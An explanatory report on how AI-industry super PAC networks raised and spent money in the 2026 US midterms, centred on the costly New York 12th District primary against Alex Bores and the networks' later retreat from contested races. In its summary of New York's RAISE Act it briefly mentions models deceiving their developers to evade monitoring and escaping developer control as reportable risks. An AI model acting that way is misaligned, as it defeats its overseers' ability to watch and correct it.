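# How AI Super PACs Changed Tactics in the 2026 US Midterms

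## The AI super PACs, their donors and their aims

Two political spending networks with money from the AI industry put only 5 percent of their direct spending in the 2026 US midterms into competitive general election races, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of federal records that The Intercept published five days before the vote. The networks had put $50.7 million into party primaries earlier in the year. Sledge linked the retreat to hostility toward AI among voters of both parties.

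The 2026 midterms, with all 435 House seats and about a third of Senate seats up for election, came while Congress was arguing over a first national law on AI. Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI super PAC networks, favors light regulation under a single national rule. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, his wife and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has the support of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and Anthropic's chief executive.

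### Super PACs, nonprofits and safe seats

Federal law limits what a person may give to a candidate for Congress and forbids companies to give anything. A super PAC, by contrast, may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It mostly buys advertising for or against a named candidate. Such spending is legally termed an independent expenditure, and the super PAC must report it, along with the names of its donors, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Super PACs accounted for $2.7 billion of the $4.4 billion in independent expenditures in the 2024 election cycle, according to the FEC (2025).

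A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is a "social welfare" organization under the tax code and need not tell the public who its donors are. It cannot make election work its primary activity, and Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that lawyers usually read this rule as limiting such work to just under half of the nonprofit's spending. An ad that praises a politician without telling anyone how to vote may not count toward that limit. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, ran an ad saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. When a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor and does not name the people who gave to the nonprofit.

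A super PAC's aims also affect when and where it spends. In a primary, a party's voters choose their candidate, who then faces the other party's candidate in the November general election. Most House districts are safe seats, which one party is almost certain to win, so the dominant party's primary in effect picks the member of Congress. Advertising can have more influence in primaries because fewer people vote and the party label, which decides most votes in November, does not help voters choose between two Democrats or two Republicans. A group that wants allies in Congress and does not much care which party they belong to therefore has good reason to spend early and in safe seats, while a group that wants to decide which party controls the House has to spend on contested races in the fall.

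### The model from crypto

The AI groups follow the method of Fairshake, a super PAC whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple Labs. Fairshake put $200 million into elections in 2024, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Sledge describes the approach as gathering a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and spending on allies, or possible allies, in both parties.

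One target was Sherrod Brown, then a Democratic senator from Ohio. Fairshake's groups bought $12 million of ads for Brown's Republican challenger, who won, according to Moore (2025) in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. When Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026, his rhetoric on crypto was noticeably more muted, according to The Intercept's *Who’s Spending in Your Congressional Election?* in May. Fairshake's donors presumably hoped for this effect. A large fund can change what politicians say even in races where it spends nothing. CNBC also credits the spending with the passage in Congress of a law on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to an ordinary currency. It is hard to tell how far the money caused that law, since the 2024 election also brought in a president who favored crypto.

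Fairshake spends through two affiliates, one for each party. Shanna Ports, a Campaign Legal Center lawyer formerly at the FEC, told The Intercept that the split helps persuade voters, because Republican voters distrust a message from a group that also supports Democrats, and Democratic voters feel the same about groups that support Republicans. The split also lets partisan donors give to only one side. Both AI networks also have one affiliate for each party.

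| Network | Central group | Affiliate for Democrats | Affiliate for Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake (crypto) | Fairshake, a super PAC | Protect Progress | Defend American Jobs |
| Leading the Future (AI) | Leading the Future, a super PAC | Think Big | American Mission |
| Public First (AI) | Public First Action, a nonprofit | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values PAC |

Leading the Future shares more with Fairshake than its structure. Andreessen Horowitz is a major funder of both. Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt lead Leading the Future. Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, has been a Fairshake spokesperson since 2023, and Moffatt runs a Republican digital firm. Moore notes that the plan to publish scorecards on candidates also has a crypto precedent.

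The new group also inherited Fairshake's need for donors who will tolerate a fund that helps both parties. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and large Democratic donor, had given $500,000 to the Fairshake network and broke with it in anger over the ads against Brown. A year later he joined the AI effort, giving only to its Democratic affiliate. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a representative was telling the press that Conway regretted giving at all. Having a separate affiliate for each party does not seem to have solved the problem.

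### Leading the Future's money

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million for AI-friendly politicians in both parties, as Fortune (2025) reported. Almost all of the money it has disclosed comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the last months of 2025 lists $25 million from a16z, $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans, and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the next quarter adds a second $25 million from a16z, bringing the total from these donors to $75.1 million.

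*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, gives a higher figure of $125 million for the funding from these donors, but this appears to count some gifts twice. The filings list each a16z gift under the firm's name and then again, in two halves, under its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The second listing only attributes the gift to the partners, so including it overstates the total by $50 million.

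Leading the Future's own claims are harder to check. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and in April 2026 it put the total for all its groups above $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Some of the gap may be money in an affiliated nonprofit, and some was probably pledges. The group had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never arrived, according to *Greg Brockman drops his second $25m gift* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. In June, Greg Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and apologized for the distraction. OpenAI employees had criticized the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. Brockman had called it a personal donation, and ten days before his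 message OpenAI had said publicly that no outside political group spoke for the company.

Leading the Future spends little of its money directly on advertising. Koltai counts about $52 million in payments from the group, including $20 million to Think Big and $20 million to American Mission. Filings show that it gave $10 million to other committees in 2025 and $5 million to each affiliate in the first quarter of 2026. It gave each another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page in a tracker of AI campaign money, shows that Think Big had received $24.5 million from Leading the Future by October 14, plus $500,000 from Conway. On the Republican side, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave only to American Mission.

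Two other groups belong to the network. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that runs issue campaigns against stricter regulation and does not disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Building the Future is a super PAC for candidates who support data centers. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows that the group began advertising only in mid-October and reported spending $2.5 million, all of it on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

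Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, but Hashim and Irwin put its super PACs' remaining cash at more than $20 million in mid-October. A lack of money therefore cannot explain why it spent so little on close races in the fall.

### Public First's money

Public First started some months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded the nonprofit at its center, Public First Action. Carson also leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC. A third super PAC, Public First PAC, works with both parties. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the three super PACs are "aligned" with the nonprofit but independent of it.

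The money, however, comes largely from the nonprofit. According to Koltai's figures, Public First Action gave the super PACs $24.3 million: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. Public First PAC then passed on most of its own funds, giving $4 million to the Democratic affiliate and $300,000 to the Republican one. Money from an unnamed donor could therefore pass through the nonprofit and two super PACs before paying for an ad.

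Anthropic, the best-known backer, has given $40 million, though by its own account none of it may directly fund campaign ads. Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million, to Public First Action, in February 2026, and many news outlets took it to be election money. Two months later, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, Anthropic disclosed that it had restricted the donation from use in federal elections. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at the federal, state or local level.

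The restriction probably matters less than it seems. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's public education work, gifts from other donors can go to elections. And if the tax rule requires election work to stay below half of the nonprofit's spending, each Anthropic dollar spent on education allows nearly a dollar of election spending from someone else. Still, Citation Needed's *Public First* goes too far in describing the super PACs as funded mainly by Anthropic, unless the company has broken its own terms.

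Most of Public First Action's donors are not publicly known. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, so more than $60 million came from others. Carson told CNBC that donors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, but the group does not intend to publish a list.

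Direct donations to the super PACs are on record. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million to Public First PAC in May. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes that the donation was personal and that the super PAC was free to spend it for or against candidates. Citation Needed's tally of donations from people at Anthropic, including Amodei's, comes to about $3.2 million. That is a substantial sum in a primary, but much less than the $24.3 million from the nonprofit.

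Estimates of the network's strength changed sharply over the year. When Transformer first reported Anthropic's restriction in the spring, it suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger". In October, Hashim wrote in Transformer that the pro-safety super PACs were a major funding force and that Leading the Future was the side in trouble. The earlier assessment was based on $3.5 million of disclosed spending and did not account for how much other donors would later give.

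### What the networks want from Congress

Both networks say they want a federal law on AI, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether it should override state AI laws. Overriding state laws this way is called preemption, and it has become the main dispute because several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not. A bill that canceled the state laws and put little in their place would leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

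Leading the Future introduced itself as the "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry" in a press release carried by Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). In a statement SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted at the time, its leaders warned of opponents who would "erect a patchwork of regulation". In May 2026, Vlasto said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the group's candidates would work for "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI". The leaders tie this goal to jobs and to the race with China.

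The most exact statement of Public First's position is the list of shared priorities that Anthropic published with its first gift. The priorities include supporting a federal framework while "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". They also include transparency from the companies that build the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and rules against the use of AI in biological weapons and cyberattacks. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, preemption of state law would be "a natural part of our constitutional order".

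On paper, then, the two sides are closer than their ads against each other would suggest, and CNBC found that they also overlap on protecting children online. Their differences are clearer in the dispute over New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI developers. Alex Bores, a state legislator, pushed an aggressive version. Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the reporting duties and penalties, which brought the act closer to a California law. Leading the Future supported the final act, and Vlasto cites this as proof that the group does not oppose state laws in general. It also spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, in large part because of the earlier version. The group seems willing to accept mild state regulation, and to care at least as much about how strict the rules are as about which government writes them.

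Each side doubts the other's motives. Hashim thinks Leading the Future wants to preempt state laws without an equivalent federal standard, but Vlasto describes its program differently. Critics of Public First suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would suit its own business. Anthropic answers that effective governance would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. Nobody expected Congress to settle these disputes before the election, and the networks were spending to shape the Congress that would take up the question next. Republicans had tried several times to preempt state laws and failed, but Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, told CNBC that preemption would be "the foundation of anything we do".

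### Smaller groups

Several other organizations spent AI money or campaigned on AI. A group of OpenAI employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC. By mid-October, it had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, a newer pro-safety group, announced $4 million in spending that month. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda.

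Meta built its own committees and aimed them mainly at state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online spending tracker, lists Forge the Future for state races in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow for Illinois. It also lists American Tech Excellence, with $45 million, and a California committee with $20 million. As of late June, these last two held most of Meta's political money but were dormant, and all of Meta's groups together had spent only $1.9 million.

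## The primaries and the New York race that took $21 million

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Sledge found that most of the primary money went to competitive races, and the Bores race accounts for much of that money. By CNBC's count, the networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June. Excluding Bores, the average was roughly $600,000 per candidate.

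The district covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, and is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country. Its longtime congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Whoever won the Democratic primary on June 23 was almost certain to take the seat in November.

### The RAISE Act

Bores, a computer engineer and a member of the state Assembly, was the lead sponsor of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Bores had already dropped a requirement for outside safety audits, which the companies refused to accept. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and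 $30 million for later ones, and a June 2025 poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with that of a weaker California law. Legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

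The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish, follow, and annually review a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

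Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act no longer bans the release of unreasonably risky models. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the whole campaign over Bores's record took place before any company had to comply.

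### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in mid-November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the act. The super PAC's leaders promised to spend $10 million. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, congratulated Bores the day the super PAC named him.

The group repeated that Congress should take the lead on AI and called Bores's views extreme, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores's supporters saw the spending as a threat to other politicians. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for the campaign, told The New Republic that the aim was to show members of Congress that regulating AI companies would lead to "complete political destruction".

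Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, also thinks the networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. In an interview for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he summed up Leading the Future's message as a warning that the group would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input.

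The choice of district supports this reading. Bores's main rival, Assembly Member Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, yet in early June Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed Bores as the only candidate in the race on whom AI super PACs had spent money. A group that only wanted to keep the act's supporters out of Congress would have gained little if Lasher won instead of Bores. Punishing the act's best-known author makes more sense if the goal was to warn legislators elsewhere.

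### The ads and the reply

Think Big, Leading the Future's affiliate for Democrats, began with an ad about AI policy, in which it argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (WYSU, 2026). It spent almost $120,000 on that ad and then $326,000 on a second one about a very different subject (City & State, 2026).

The second ad attacked Bores over Palantir, the data company where he worked from 2014 to 2019. Palantir supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, and the ad said Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE". Bores helped lead Palantir's partnerships with the federal government for most of his last year and a half there, but he denies ever working on the ICE contract and says he quit because he objected to that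 work. His lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Think Big kept the ad on the air.

*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) points out that Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's founding backers, co-founded Palantir. Josh Vlasto, the group's co-leader, said of the choice of subject, "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue." He was probably right, since few Democratic voters in Manhattan would turn against a candidate for regulating AI companies, but many might over deportations.

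Public First joined the race in February. Its Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, put in $450,000 after Think Big had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Groups supporting Bores told voters in ads that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat and that he was "standing up to Big Tech". One ad, quoted by ArcaMax, praised him for writing the RAISE Act "to put real safeguards on A.I.", whereas most AI-funded ads in other races did not mention AI.

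Two more super PACs backed Bores. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, the crypto company that helps fund Fairshake, paid for one of them, You Can Push Back. He told the Associated Press that the decision came directly from "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". The other, Dream NYC, got most of its money from two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff did not all back their president's side. By early June, Transformer had recorded 21 donations from OpenAI employees to Bores's own campaign, worth $57,500, while Anthropic employees had given $186,000.

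The help also gave Bores's rivals something to attack. At a debate, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher suggested Bores would be beholden to the part of the technology industry paying for the ads. Leading the Future had been making the same argument. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress.

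Much of the money arrived late. In a June 10 filing, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported a running total of $3.9 million for Bores. Less than two weeks later, Public First's total was about $13 million.

### Counting the money

The published totals differ mainly because they cover different groups. Sledge's $21.3 million includes only the Leading the Future and Public First networks, and it combines spending for and against Bores. Since Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million, Public First must have spent about $13 million, the figure NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave on election night.

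Transformer's wider count adds Dream NYC and Larsen's group, which raises the total for Bores to $19.4 million. Nguyen (2026) used this count in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, published in The Verge on the day of the vote. Rogelberg's figures in Fortune three days later match it, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a similar tally by Politico, with about $18 million for Bores.

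*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), published in The Next Web after the November election, attributes about $15 million to Public First alone. That figure may also include Dream NYC, because Public First's $13 million and the $1.7 million that ArcaMax reports for Dream NYC add up to $14.7 million.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted |
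|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | June 23 | about $8 million | about $13 million | The two networks |
| Nguyen | June 23 | $8.15 million | $19.4 million | The two networks, Dream NYC and You Can Push Back |
| City & State | After the June 23 vote | about $8 million | about $18 million | Think Big, Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's group |
| Rogelberg | June 26 | $8 million | $19 million | Leading the Future and "pro-safety" super PACs, including Public First |
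| Sledge | October 29 | $21.3 million for both sides together | (included at left) | The two networks |
| Stan | November 5 | more than $8.1 million | about $15 million | Described as the two networks |

Shortly before the vote, Leading the Future told The New Republic that Anthropic and its allies had spent $21 million across five super PACs. That figure, which is easy to confuse with Sledge's, covers only the support for Bores and is somewhat higher than Transformer's count.

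Headlines that describe the $27 million as a contest between Anthropic and OpenAI also overstate the companies' role. The donors included people connected to both companies, but Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections and OpenAI has disowned the political groups. Some of the outside money was not about AI. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total from all outside groups above $40 million. Beyond the $27 million, about $10 million came from a pro-Lasher super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, behind one in Kentucky the same year, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

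### Lasher's win and what each side made of it

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, and Schlossberg came third with 11 percent. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future had succeeded in defeating Bores, which NOTUS called one of the group's first wins in a competitive election. The group said surprisingly little about it. Asked about Bores's loss, Vlasto said only that the organization would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

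Leading the Future gave its fullest account of the race in a statement to The New Republic before the vote, in which it blamed Anthropic and its allies for starting the spending war and said it was "proud to stand against that unprecedented effort". The order of events in the race does not support this, because Leading the Future announced its campaign in November and had spent more than $1 million before Public First's affiliate entered. Its case is stronger if the dispute began earlier, over state AI laws. Kovacevich argues that Leading the Future was created because Anthropic was supporting such legislation, and doubts that any of the spending would have happened otherwise.

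Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors AI safety laws, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Liz Smith, a Democratic strategist in New York, agreed that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies took an interest.

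This is plausible but hard to prove. A state legislator in a crowded race often starts with low support, and Bores also benefited from more than $19 million in supportive spending and from the campaign's work. The attacks may have lost Bores some votes while attracting money and attention that won others. A poll in May had Bores and Lasher nearly tied, and NPR's report for WNYC, *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores.

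Lasher, who campaigned on housing and affordability, also benefited from a long career in Democratic politics and endorsements from Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg. When The New Yorker informally canvassed the district, voters were as concerned about affordability, Israel and opposing President Trump as about AI, according to Nguyen. Bores's loss is therefore poor evidence that Democratic voters rejected AI regulation.

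Leading the Future gained very little on policy. Lasher supports the RAISE Act and a moratorium on building data centers, and Rogelberg reports that he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told the Associated Press a week before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". Carson was only partly right, because Public First had wanted to show that it could elect a prominent champion of regulation, as Kovacevich noted, and it spent about $13 million without doing so.

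The effect on other legislators matters more, since influencing them was probably the purpose of the attack. Anyone thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could see that Bores had drawn $8 million of hostile ads and lost, but also that the attacks had brought more than twice as much money to his defense. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Carson described this as Public First's goal, saying that candidates should not have to fear "the Death Star" whenever they took up AI policy. Leading the Future needed the race to give legislators only reasons for fear, but it also gave them reasons for confidence.

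Bores says the spending made AI a bigger issue than the campaign had intended. "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI", Bores told supporters after losing, but powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". In September, Bores started a nonprofit called Who Decides to help Democratic-leaning groups agree on an AI agenda. It had already raised $10 million. Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had been in touch since the primary, along with 16 members of Congress in the previous week. The members of Congress got in touch after a well-publicized resignation at Anthropic prompted them to, so the primary explains only some of this interest.

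### Primaries in other states

Kovacevich said in June that the New York race was the only one so far that both sides of the AI industry had fought over. It was also an attack campaign from the start, whereas in North Carolina, Illinois and Texas the networks mostly spent money promoting candidates they liked.

In North Carolina's 4th District, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $1.6 million in the final week to support Representative Valerie Foushee, who defeated Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner. The race suggests that Public First doesn't always back the candidate who is toughest on the industry, because Allam wanted a federal ban on new AI data centers, which Foushee opposed. These details come from *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026), an opinion article by the communications director of Justice Democrats, which supported Allam.

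Leading the Future had mixed results in Illinois. It spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, who beat several opponents to her left in the 8th District, according to Fox News. It also backed Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost in the 2nd District. Transformer lists two payments for Jackson totaling about $313,000, which may not be the full amount.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that at least seven Texas congressional candidates had received more than $2.8 million from AI-linked super PACs by April. Candidates these groups backed won in the 8th and 10th Districts. American Mission spent at least $579,000 in March for Tom Sell, who went to a runoff in the 19th.

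Outside New York, Transformer's mid-April list of the top races shows five wins for candidates with AI money, one loss and the Texas runoff. Leading the Future's co-leader Zac Moffatt cited its "recent success" in primaries as a reason to expand into more races. The record is less impressive than it looks, because the groups could choose whom to support. Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who nearly always win. Foushee is an incumbent, but Chris Gober won the nomination for an open seat in Texas's 10th District.

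The networks did well when they spent modest sums on candidates with good prospects, but much less well in the races where they spent the most. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, and Axios wrote in July that the largest spending might be yet to come.

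## The retreat from contested general election races

The two networks did not mount the bigger fall campaign that Axios had thought likely. By October 26, eight days before the election, they had spent $8.5 million on general election races, about a sixth of the $50.7 million they had spent on primaries. Both totals come from The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), a podcast released the day after Sledge's article. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of the article, attributes $7.4 million of the general election spending to Leading the Future and $1.1 million to Public First, which had spent nothing on the general election until a few days earlier.

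The Bores race makes the drop look larger. Without the $21.3 million spent on that primary, the networks' primary spending falls to $29.4 million, which is still more than three times their general election spending.

Public First cut back more sharply than its rival. Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, according to CNBC reporting republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Subtracting that from the published combined totals for the two networks leaves roughly $20 million to $27 million for Public First, so the $1.1 million it spent in October was about a twentieth of its primary spending. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races when Brad Carson told CNBC that it planned to spend in 50 to 60 by the end of the midterms.

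Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a Public First spokesperson, nevertheless told The Intercept, "Leading the Future is going dark. Its biggest backers are walking away." The second sentence was partly true, since the Brockmans had stopped giving. But by then Leading the Future had spent almost seven times as much on the general election as Public First.

Both networks could have spent more. Public First's three super PACs held only about $2.1 million in total at the end of June, based on balances Axios reported. But Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by then and could have sent them more, within the limits on its election work. Bot Mutiny notes that Leading the Future's network had $34 million in cash according to its most recent report before October 26. That balance may date from the end of September, because Hashim and Irwin gave a lower estimate for mid-October, of more than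 $20 million.

### How The Intercept reached 5 percent

Sledge took the networks' spending from FEC records and used independent race ratings to decide which general election races were competitive. The analysis covers only the two networks' independent expenditures, not issue advertising by the affiliated nonprofits or spending by smaller AI groups. For Leading the Future, Sledge used ratings from the analytics site FiftyPlusOne. By those ratings, 31 percent of the network's general election money had gone to competitive races.

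The Intercept sued OpenAI, one of the companies involved, in federal court in 2024 over the use of its copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT, and it disclosed in the article that the case was ongoing. The lawsuit is a reason for caution about the article's interpretation, including its headline claim that "Everyone Hates AI". It matters less for the spending figures, which come from public filings.

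The published numbers nearly reproduce the 5 percent figure. Leading the Future spent 31 percent of its $7.4 million, or about $2.3 million, on contested races. That is about 4 percent of the $59.2 million the two networks spent on the primaries and the general election combined. For the share to round to 5 percent, Public First must have spent at least $400,000 of its $1.1 million on contested races.

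White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's competitive 8th District. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed and runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, published that figure the day after the election and does not say when the money was spent. If most of it was spent before October 26, the networks' spending on contested races was about $2.9 million, or 5 percent of the total.

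The percentage changes a great deal with what goes into the denominator:

| Spending through October 26 | Contested general election races | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks' total, counting only Leading the Future's contested races | $2.3 million | $59.2 million | 4% |
| Same total, adding $600,000 from Public First | $2.9 million | $59.2 million | 5% |
| Same, without the Bores primary | $2.9 million | $37.9 million | 8% |
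| General election money only | $2.9 million | $8.5 million | 34% |

The networks put about a third of their fall money into contested races, but they spent so little in the fall that this came to only 5 percent of their spending for the year, including the primaries. The 5 percent figure makes sense for judging where their money went over the whole year, but the 34 percent figure is more informative about what they did after the primaries, although it is based on only two races if the Colorado money accounts for the difference.

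The networks mostly stayed out of close elections between a Democrat and a Republican, although most of their primary money had gone to races where the outcome was in doubt.

The result also depends on which races a rater counts as contested. In April, for example, Fox News described Montana's 1st District as reliably Republican when Leading the Future announced support for Aaron Flint there, but the day after the election White still listed the race as too close to call. American Mission spent $590,428 on Flint, according to Stan. Even if it had spent all of that money in the general election before October 26, and The Intercept had counted the race as contested, the networks' share would have risen only to about 6 percent.

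### Nominees who got no more help

The networks supported some candidates in primaries but not in the close general election races that followed. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st District, according to White. Buckhout then faced the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, in a competitive race. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future spent money on only one contested general election race, which was not Buckhout's.

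Guardrails Alliance, the pro-regulation super PAC, did spend $612,000 against Buckhout. The group had announced in early October that it would oppose AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Buckhout therefore became a target in the fall because another AI super PAC had helped her in the primary, though that PAC was no longer involved.

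Public First also spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in the Republican primary for Alabama's 2nd District and $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska's Republican Senate primary. Both had competitive races in November, but White lists no general election spending by Public First for either candidate.

### Paying for near-certain winners

Leading the Future spent about $5.1 million of its $7.4 million in uncompetitive general election races. Advertising in such races can hardly change who wins, so the group must have had some other purpose for the money.

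Spending in a safe seat's primary has a clear purpose, because the winner usually goes on to take the seat. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million helping Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston win Republican primaries in Georgia's 10th and 1st Districts, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). Both districts were safely Republican. White's *Election results* shows that in New York's solidly Democratic 15th District, crypto and AI super PACs together spent $2.8 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres, all but $5,000 of it in the primary.

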